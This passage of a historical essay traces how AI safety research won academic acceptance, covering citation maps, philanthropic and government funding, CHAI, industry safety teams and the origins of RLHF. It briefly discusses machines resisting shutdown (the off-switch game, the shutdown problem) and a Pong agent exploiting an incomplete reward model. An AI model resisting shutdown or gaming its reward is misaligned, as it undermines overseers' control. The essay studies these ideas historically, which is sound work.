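The growth of robustness research closely matches the timing of work on adversarial examples. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow rapidly from around 2017. The two most cited papers are those by Szegedy and Goodfellow, and the largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. The open letter and *Concrete Problems* also came before the rapid growth, so timing alone doesn't rule them out as causes. But if they had been the main cause, the literature would probably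 cover all kinds of robustness, and it instead concentrates on adversarial examples, which neither of them introduced.

Interpretability research had yet another origin. Its most cited paper by far is a 2014 study by Zeiler and Fergus of what happens inside image-recognition networks. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged this research there, because the law refers to a person's right to an explanation. Deep learning had produced systems that worked well but that nobody understood, so scientists had a reason to study them even without Russell's influence.

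Reward learning is the area closest to the agenda's technical layer, but it grew less sharply than the other two. Researchers were already publishing on it steadily in the early 2010s. Its three most cited works are a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, one of which Russell co-wrote in 2000, fourteen years before he began his campaign. Toner and Acharya call the area a more awkward fit for AI safety than the other two, because much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. So even in this area, much of the literature would probably have existed without the agenda.

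The map may understate Russell's influence. Papers that used deep reinforcement learning to learn rewards could have fallen into general clusters that Toner and Acharya excluded. Their map also ends before most of the work on large language models. But their keywords covered the agenda fairly broadly, including "value learning", "corrigibility" and "inverse reinforcement learning", so they probably would not have missed a large separate literature on assistance games.

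Toner and Acharya also describe a ninth cluster, not counted in the total, of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. Its most cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems* discusses cleaning robots and speech recognition, so its place among these books suggests that, by the early 2020s, people often cited it when they discussed AI risk in general. Its citations therefore don't show that it produced the thousands of papers on adversarial examples. None of the most cited works that Toner and Acharya name in any area comes from Russell's campaign after 2014.

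### What citation counts can show

Work outside the agenda has higher raw citation counts. Toner and Acharya reported more than 6,000 citations for *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in February 2022. *Concrete Problems* has since passed 3,600 on Google Scholar, but the ratio between these numbers means little because the dates differ and databases count citations differently. A citation also does not show that the cited work changed anything. Researchers cite papers to acknowledge a debt, to disagree, to reassure reviewers that they know the field, or because everyone else does.

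Papers that add equally to a citation count can depend on the cited work to different degrees. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) mentions assistance games in its review of earlier work and explains how its approach differs from most of that literature. Deleting the reference would probably not have changed the experiment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) goes a little further and lists uncertainty about rewards as one of three ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown, alongside indifference to shutdown and ignorance of it. The paper on solving assistance games faster could not have existed without Berkeley's definition of those games.

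Many other citations of *Concrete Problems* use it to organise the subject. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called it an excellent introduction two years after it appeared. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains AI safety using the cleaning robot and the groups of problems from *Concrete Problems*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists it among related agendas, and notes that many of its own research directions could count as approaches to the 2015 priorities. Such citations matter because a shared list of problems helps strangers see that they work in the same field, but they don't show that anyone chose a research project because of the list.

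Someone could estimate how much each work influenced later research by taking a random sample of the papers that cite it and recording whether they use its definitions, methods or experiments or merely mention it. Interviews with the authors would help too, because the most important influence on a project may be a conversation or lecture that its papers don't cite.

Such a study would still have to divide the credit for papers that drew on both sides. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark and takes its headings from it. Under side effects, it cites inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the reward function it receives as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted, and it treats the method's partial success as a sign that practical progress is possible. Hadfield-Menell developed inverse reward design at Berkeley, where Russell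 was one of his supervisors, according to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast. The paper therefore took the problem's name from Amodei and colleagues and its evidence of progress from the work of Russell's student.

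## Who paid for academic safety research

Doctoral students who have found a publishable safety problem still need funding to work on it. In American computer science, that funding usually comes from a professor's research grant, which pays the student's stipend and tuition and can also buy the professor time away from teaching. Departments consider grants when they hire and promote, so building a career on a subject without funders is risky. A first grant for a new subject pays for some research and also gives other academics reason to think the subject could support them.

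According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, supporting four doctoral students for up to five years costs about $1 million, or $250,000 each.

Before 2015, there was hardly any money of this kind for AI safety. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI was outside the universities and Bostrom's institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, so a computer science student who shared their worries had nowhere obvious to apply.

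### The 2015 grant round

In January 2015, days after the open letter, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research. The institute invited proposals the same month and set 1 March as the first deadline. The call, reproduced in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years. Recipients could spend the money on salaries for students and postdoctoral researchers, or on releasing professors from teaching.

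About 300 researchers applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants, requesting a total of $105 million, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, thought that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000. In July the institute announced 37 winners. It has reported the total awarded as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the grants listed in its annual report add up to $6.7 million.

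Of the round's 37 recipients, 29 worked or studied at universities, and those 29 received 86 per cent of the listed money. Most of them were professors or researchers, though Christiano and Steinhardt were still doctoral students. Seven grants went to people at non-profits, including two at MIRI, and one went to a Swiss AI laboratory.

The technical part of Russell's agenda got a small share of the money. Russell received $342,727 for a project on value alignment, which was the largest of the 32 project grants but only 5 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy names him, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano as leaders of projects on machines that learn human values, and their three grants together made up about 9 per cent of the total. Bostrom received $1.5 million, more than four times as much as Russell, for a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge. Much of the rest funded work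 on subjects such as proving software correct, detecting unfamiliar inputs, the risks of automated trading, and human control of weapons. Only two of the 37 grant titles mention superintelligence.

The number of applications shows that a lack of money had been holding researchers back. Within about six weeks, hundreds put their names to proposals for keeping AI beneficial, and the institute had to reject nearly nine in ten. But some of them must have been drawn by the money. The call covered verification, computer security and the economics of employment, so many applicants could have presented their existing work as AI safety. Open Philanthropy, explaining its contribution, also writes that the first round contained significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the institute's estimate.

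It is uncertain how much of the research would have happened without the institute's grants. The institute intended them for work too long-term or speculative for ordinary funders, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Open Philanthropy still thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found other funding, but doubted that most would have.

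The terms also put off some of the academics the round was meant to attract. The institute let universities take at most 15 per cent for overheads such as buildings and administration, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. The institute also advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were considering withdrawing, and believes the round may have lost some strong proposals from leading institutions because of the pressure to keep budgets small. It suggests this is one reason the winners included relatively little deep learning. The round therefore did least for that field, then the fastest-growing part of AI, and can explain little of the later boom in research on adversarial examples, which are mostly a problem of deep networks.

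### The grants to CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to set up CHAI under Russell. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes this grant as the centre's main source of funds. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

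Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives the funder's reasons for supporting the centre. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let people already committed to the subject spend more of their time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for AI safety within machine learning and AI. It was studying how philanthropists had built academic fields, and had the impression that successful attempts very often included new university centres.

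All three reasons concern academic acceptance, and the third is practically a definition of it. Open Philanthropy was deliberately trying to bring about that acceptance, which makes its money a more plausible cause than a grant that merely happened to help, although its intention doesn't show that the plan worked. Its forecast was modest, giving a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

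Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists two further grants to CHAI. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records $11,955,246 over five years, awarded in January 2021, which Open Philanthropy intended to expand research and student training. Together with the first grant, these come to $17.7 million. The total reported for June 2022 is lower, at $17.1 million, probably because it predates a change the funder made to the 2021 amount in April 2024.

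CHAI also benefited from grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that assists university researchers. One Open Philanthropy grant of $705,000 helped pay machine learning researchers who worked with CHAI, and another of $1,126,160 went towards a computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it. Including these two grants, Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI comes to at least $19.5 million, nearly three times the listed value of the whole 2015 round.

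Conventional funders also supported Russell, but on a smaller scale. In 2016 he had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that supports research in many subjects. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 to $10 million, but the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Without its grant, CHAI would probably have started later or much smaller.

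### Fellowships and later calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy also supported doctoral students directly, wherever they were studying.

| Class | Students | Approximate total | Average per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The figures for the other two classes come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The averages differ partly because some students had less of their degree left. The 2022 class, for example, included Adam Gleave, who was already in his fifth year.

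*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021), a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, offered a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees for up to five years. It also invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. The fellowship can't have determined whether those students did a doctorate, but it could still have changed what they worked on, since a student with independent money depends less on a supervisor's grants.

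Good Ventures lists the selection criteria as academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. Applicants did not have to work on assistance games or any other particular problem, and fellows had a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. The programme therefore favoured people concerned with AI's long-term effects, a concern Russell shared with Bostrom and the effective altruists, but left the choice of method open.

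Open Philanthropy's later calls for proposals moved further from the mathematical work at Berkeley. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, one was for near-term, tractable work on modern neural networks, including interpretability and robustness. These topics are much closer to the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than to assistance games. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another call for technical safety research, with a budget of about $40 million, six times the 2015 round. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

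The Future of Life Institute has run its own fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, and has shared the cost of some with Open Philanthropy. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, according to the institute's *Fellowships*.

### Public money

The American government took up the subject in 2016. In June the White House helped organise a workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for AI. Two recipients of Future of Life Institute grants, Dietterich and Carnegie Mellon University's Manuela Veloso, took part, according to the institute's progress reports. In October the government published its first national plan for AI research, which made the safety and security of AI systems one of seven strategies. The plan also discussed long-term safety and "value alignment", a phrase in the title of Russell's 2015 grant.

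A government planning AI research would have consulted Dietterich and Veloso even without Russell's campaign, because each was either a past president of AAAI or nearing the end of a term as president. The plan's section on value alignment is better evidence of Russell's influence than its general commitment to safety, which AAAI's leaders had favoured since 2009.

The plan had no budget for safety. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's grant round, spread over three years, was worth roughly $2.2 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of that. CHAI's founding grant was worth another 0.1 per cent. A professor interested only in funding would have had better options in most other areas of AI.

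In 2023 NSF, the main public funder of academic computer science in the United States, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, which was less than 3 per cent of the more than $700 million NSF spends on AI research each year. The programme still mattered for academic standing, because departments value NSF grants and professors know the review process. Since Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it, part of the programme's effect on acceptance was also an effect of philanthropy.

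According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when half a dozen national institutes and agencies were entering what had been a "one-donor field". In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, with partners including companies and other governments. These programmes help explain why academic work on safety continued to grow, but they came too late to have changed researchers' opinion of it.

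*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also finds that funding and research activity have rarely matched. Interpretability received only about $1 million in the grants the paper counts, but attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. AI governance, by contrast, received more money than its publications would predict. The interpretability result probably exaggerates the mismatch, because companies and general research grants also pay for such work. Even so, dedicated safety grants seem very unlikely to have caused most of the growth in broad AI safety. They could have mattered much more for narrow AI safety, which has fewer commercial uses and fewer alternative funders.

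### Did the money or the professor come first?

Perhaps rich donors who feared AI would have paid for academic research whatever Russell did, and would simply have found another professor. Or perhaps Russell's standing attracted the money and made it respectable for other academics to accept. The funders' own records make it possible to compare the dates:

- **2011:** Staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy, talk to MIRI and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major donor to MIRI.
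- **February and April 2014:** Open Philanthropy's staff interview Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon.
- **January 2015:** They attend the Puerto Rico conference. The open letter appears, and Musk makes his donation.
- **March 2015:** Open Philanthropy names risks from AI as a priority.
- **Early 2016:** It makes them a major focus for the year and begins concrete talks with Berkeley about a centre.
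- **August 2016:** It funds CHAI.

Open Philanthropy's interest began more than three years before Russell's first essay on Edge, so the agenda can't have caused it. GiveWell's staff looked into the subject partly because their readers were interested in MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, which was the original influence in this case.

When Open Philanthropy began investigating AI risk, it already knew the arguments and focused on finding out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. It paused its investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and named AI risk as a priority two months after attending. That order fits the view that academic support led funders to commit money they already had available.

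The open letter may have affected what Open Philanthropy could fund more than how seriously it took the danger. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about the question, then people who ought to be examining it were not, which was also a reason for concern. Since it would have reached the same conclusion either way, it had probably made up its mind on other grounds. But the letter and the conference led to the first call for proposals aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and without such a call Open Philanthropy would have had little academic research to support.

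Musk gave academic agreement more credit. When he announced his gift, he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports the statement and attributes the donation to that widespread agreement. This supports the second reading, but the source is a press release by the organisation that received the money. Musk was also not a neutral observer, since he was already an adviser to CSER and had attended the conference. The letter more likely gave him a cause he could support through universities than persuaded him that AI safety mattered.

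Money had also helped to produce the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn paid for the entire Puerto Rico conference. The institute spent about 5 per cent of its $2.9 million, or roughly $145,000, on conferences in 2015, mostly on Puerto Rico. A small gift from a donor who was already worried therefore came before the scientists' public agreement, and a gift about 70 times larger came after it.

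The evidence that Russell was hard to replace is stronger for CHAI. In early 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI had become a priority. He wrote that staff time was scarcer than money and that he wasn't sure of finding very large projects to fund that year. He wanted leading AI researchers to think through the risks, but thought their fields gave them little incentive to do so. Later that year the organisation judged Russell more focused on these risks "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". It had already interviewed Dietterich and Mitchell, and had read the proposals from about 300 researchers.

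A funder is likely to praise the person it has just funded, and Berkeley's staff reviewed the text before publication. But the comparison is specific, and it agrees with what Karnofsky wrote before he had a centre to announce. It also fits the records of the other candidates. Dietterich was working on robustness and thought loss of control was a remote danger. Selman joined CHAI as a collaborator, but his own 2015 grant was $24,950. Younger people at Berkeley, such as Anca Dragan, had the technical interest but weren't senior enough to reassure a department or attract colleagues from other universities.

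If Russell had stayed out of AI safety, Open Philanthropy would probably still have spent the money on AI risk. More of it might have gone to MIRI, Bostrom and individual students, since a fellowship programme doesn't need a famous professor. Academic work on robustness would have lost little. But a centre for narrow AI safety inside a leading computer science department would have needed another senior scientist, and finding one might have taken several years. Russell therefore mainly determined where the money went, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the effective altruists deserve more of the credit for there being money to spend.

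His standing mattered less in making the money respectable. The first recipients in 2015 included the serving president of AAAI (Dietterich), a past president (Veloso), and the president of IJCAI (Francesca Rossi), and a young researcher who worried about taking Musk's money could point to any of them. Kumar quotes Rossi as saying that the programme filled a gap in international funding.

### The donors' influence on the field

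If worried donors paid for so much of narrow AI safety, its acceptance could partly reflect their priorities rather than academics' own judgement. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives the most developed account of how this could happen. It describes four ways people in the field develop and spread their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In a talk on the same research, summarised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argued that members' positions across industry, universities and policy organisations ensure that they continue to influence debate. *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, likewise argues that this culture drives much current research and policymaking.

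The funding records offer some support. The 2015 call for proposals gave priority to research on keeping AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than it was then, and accepted near-term work mainly as a first step towards that. Applicants therefore had a reason to describe ordinary projects in terms of a distant danger. The round also gave $49,310 for forecasting to AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of conference authors.

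The agenda, *Concrete Problems* and the funders also had people in common. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 applications, and Steinhardt, another of its advisers, received $88,050 from that round for a summer programme. Both co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the following year. Daniel Dewey, Russell's co-author on the 2015 research priorities, became the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for the 2019 and 2021 fellowship classes and for one of the grants that supported CHAI. His career is a documented link between the agenda and the funding, but it equally links the funding to his former employer, Bostrom's institute. With so few people involved, it is difficult to treat the three as independent causes.

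Outside experts reviewed the proposals in 2015, and the winners included critics of autonomous weapons, economists and specialists in software verification, so the donors did not simply pay for the answers they wanted. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research would prove useful, and said it was pleased by the variety. It also judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. Although Open Philanthropy was a funder judging a process it took part in, the list of grants supports its view. Governments and companies also choose the subjects they fund, so research on AI safety is not less genuine than research on speech recognition just because funders chose the subject.

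The criticism applies much more to narrow AI safety than to the whole subject. Papers on adversarial examples and interpretability multiplied with little help from these donors, and the professors who wrote them were not responding to Open Philanthropy's priorities. By contrast, a student at CHAI in 2018 who chose to study how a machine learns human goals could probably do so partly because of funding from a donor who feared advanced AI.

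Philanthropy may even have slowed academic acceptance in one respect, by paying for many of the institutions that researchers worried about existential risk built outside universities. Transformer suggests that this independence freed them from some of academia's burdens but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Researchers who could draw a salary from MIRI had less need to persuade hiring committees or conference reviewers, and professors who never met these researchers had fewer chances to change their minds about them.

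## Safety teams in industry

Most machine learning professors had no reason to read MIRI's reports, but they did read DeepMind's papers. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had built programs that learned to play Atari games from screen images, and others that beat champions at Go. Many doctoral students hoped to work there or at OpenAI. When these laboratories began hiring people to work on AI safety, the subject gained employers that academics admired.

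Safety researchers at the laboratories published at the same conferences as academics and used kinds of experiments that academics recognised. They released code and models for others to build on. A young professor could cite this work without defending Bostrom or MIRI, because it came from the most successful part of her own field. If Russell's agenda produced these teams, it was partly responsible for their influence. Otherwise, their work is a rival explanation for the acceptance of AI safety.

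### The first teams

DeepMind's founders were thinking about the dangers of AI before Russell began his campaign. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, says that Demis Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best developers in a single team. It also says that Elon Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. That was months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's first Edge essay.

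Musk failed to buy DeepMind, but he later attended a meeting of its safety board. He then helped found OpenAI in December 2015. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that Musk had used what he heard at the meeting to double-cross him. Rivalry therefore probably contributed as much to OpenAI's founding as fear of AI.

DeepMind had a safety group by mid-2017. Business Insider reported that the group had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, but could not establish when DeepMind had formed it. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were working on safety by June 2017, a year after co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he was one of the alignment team's two leaders by early 2022. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose.

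| Laboratory | Early safety researchers | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Krakovna | Harvard; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| DeepMind | Leike | also a research associate at Bostrom's institute |
| DeepMind | Ortega | a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning |
| OpenAI | Christiano | Berkeley, in theoretical computer science |
| OpenAI | Amodei | Google Brain |
| Anthropic | Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI |

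None of these people came from Russell's group. CHAI opened only in August 2016, so it had no graduates when DeepMind and OpenAI began hiring. Their closest connection is to the broad layer of the agenda, through Krakovna's and Christiano's ties to the Future of Life Institute, but both were interested in AI safety before the open letter.

### What the researchers gave as their reasons

Leike's stated interests were close to Russell's. On his website, quoted by Business Insider, he asked how to "design or learn a good objective function" and how to give agents an incentive to act in people's interests. He could have picked up these questions from Russell or at Bostrom's institute.

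The laboratories' papers show more clearly whom they credited. The first major joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It says that the difficulty of specifying a good reward function underlies recent concerns about AI, and cites a 2016 magazine article by Russell, along with Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems*.

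Russell no longer appeared in the references five years later, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT model. The paper cites Bostrom on the problems of superhuman systems and MIRI's paper on the shutdown problem as an example of abstract theory, but nothing on assistance games. A missing citation doesn't prove a lack of influence, but if Russell had been the main source, it would be odd for the paper to still cite Bostrom and MIRI but not him.

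After Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, the merged company's safety team also described its purpose in terms closer to Bostrom's than to Russell's. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, call it the company's main team for technical approaches to existential risk. The founders' worries and the community around Bostrom therefore explain the early teams better than the beneficial AI agenda does.

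### How reinforcement learning from human feedback began

The laboratories' most influential contribution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. A program acted in its environment, and the researchers showed a person pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, called them equal, or said that they couldn't compare them.
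2. A neural network called a reward model learned to give higher scores to the clips people preferred.
3. The program used ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its score from the reward model, which produced new behaviour for people to compare.

The reward model treats a person's choice as evidence about a hidden score. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers A is:

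P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

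The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. They had no obvious way to write a reward function for a backflip, but people could recognise a good backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward, after 700 comparisons. The results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the program drove better in one racing game than a standard algorithm given the real score, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

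One failure was a small example of what concerned Russell. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

The experiments were cheap enough for a university to repeat. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. The experiments used games and simulators that academics already had, so a student could study how AI systems learn human preferences without access to anything secret.

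### From backflips to InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers next tried the method on language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a model needed very little human feedback to learn to continue a passage in a more positive or more descriptive style. Summarising was less successful, and the paper calls the resulting models "smart copiers". The researchers released code, smaller trained models and some of the human judgements.

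*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a model using a reward learned from their choices. Human judges preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). This result was important to natural language processing researchers, who had usually trained models to imitate the reference summaries.

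InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which Ouyang and colleagues used to train GPT-3. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs with the same comparison formula as in 2017. Finally, they trained the main model to increase this quantity:

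reward model's score − β × log(new model's probability of the answer / earlier model's probability of the answer)

The second term penalises the new model for moving too far from the version trained on the contractors' examples, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scored too highly. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some of GPT-3's original training into their preferred version, because RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard language tasks.

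In 2022, the contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias, and it usually followed harmful instructions.

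The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Researchers who had thought safety reduced performance now had an alignment method that made a product more useful. This probably made alignment easier for academics to accept, because someone who wanted better language models could work on it without any opinion about superintelligence. But it also means the paper's popularity is weak evidence of concern about safety.

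### What RLHF takes from the agenda and leaves out

RLHF and Russell's programme both reject the assumption that a designer can write down the right objective. In both, the machine learns the objective from what people do and allows for their mistakes. RLHF's formula for comparisons assumes, like the off-switch game, that people choose more reliably when the difference between two options is larger. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

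Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their work could be seen as a specific kind of assistance game, one in which the human can only state preferences. But the human in an assistance game is a player who may teach the robot deliberately, whereas InstructGPT's contractors just ranked the answers they were shown.

RLHF also leaves out the machine's continuing uncertainty about its objective, which is the most distinctive part of Russell's proposal. Christiano and colleagues measured uncertainty roughly. They trained several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the comparisons, and mostly asked people about clips on which the models disagreed. But the program maximised the average of the models' scores, so disagreement between them did not make it more cautious. Choosing questions based on disagreement also made results worse on some tasks.

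The robot in the off-switch game lets the human decide because it accounts for the chance that its action will turn out badly, whereas a program that maximises an average score would act at once. RLHF can teach a chatbot to ask questions if people reward it for asking, but it would then be asking out of learned habit, not because it is unsure what people want. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model cannot replace this uncertainty, because it is the same whether the reward model is right or badly mistaken.

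RLHF would very probably have appeared without assistance games. Christiano and colleagues list research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. They mainly added scale, using deep networks on harder tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Legg and four others, developed reward learning into a research programme, and Ouyang and colleagues adopted its aim of making models follow users' intentions. Assistance games described a more general problem, but the laboratories didn't need that description to build their systems.

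### Papers from companies and universities

Universities published more safety papers than the leading companies, but the companies' papers received more citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. It covered research on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025.

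| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability, unadjusted | 795 | 383 |
| Papers on safety and reliability, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, adjusted | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The adjustment divides each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. On this measure, the companies produced 37 per cent of the safety papers. Safety papers made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with an eighth at the universities.

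The 37 per cent figure depends heavily on which institutions were sampled. Strauss and colleagues chose them for their significant research contributions, which is reasonable for comparing leading institutions but not for measuring the whole field. The sample omits Oxford, Cambridge and every university in Canada and China. A wider sample would probably give universities a larger share, because hundreds of other universities publish on AI, while few other companies publish as much as these five.

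The search terms left out much of the work most relevant to Russell. A paper had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract, which would exclude most papers on assistance games or adversarial images. But the definition of safety was broad and included privacy, bias and testing. Strauss and colleagues also collected research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, but not from Meta's. The figures therefore describe broad safety research on language models, and can't show who led narrow AI safety before those models became important.

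The citation totals in the table cover all generative AI, including papers unrelated to safety. For safety and reliability alone, Strauss and colleagues find that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The gap may be larger, because the InstructGPT paper appears to be missing from their data. It had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's papers in the table. The companies' safety work was therefore prominent among researchers, although many who cited it may have been interested only in improving chatbots.

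Academics may not be able to rely on company research in future. Strauss and colleagues find some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, or that its staff have moved to product work.

### Whether the agenda produced the teams

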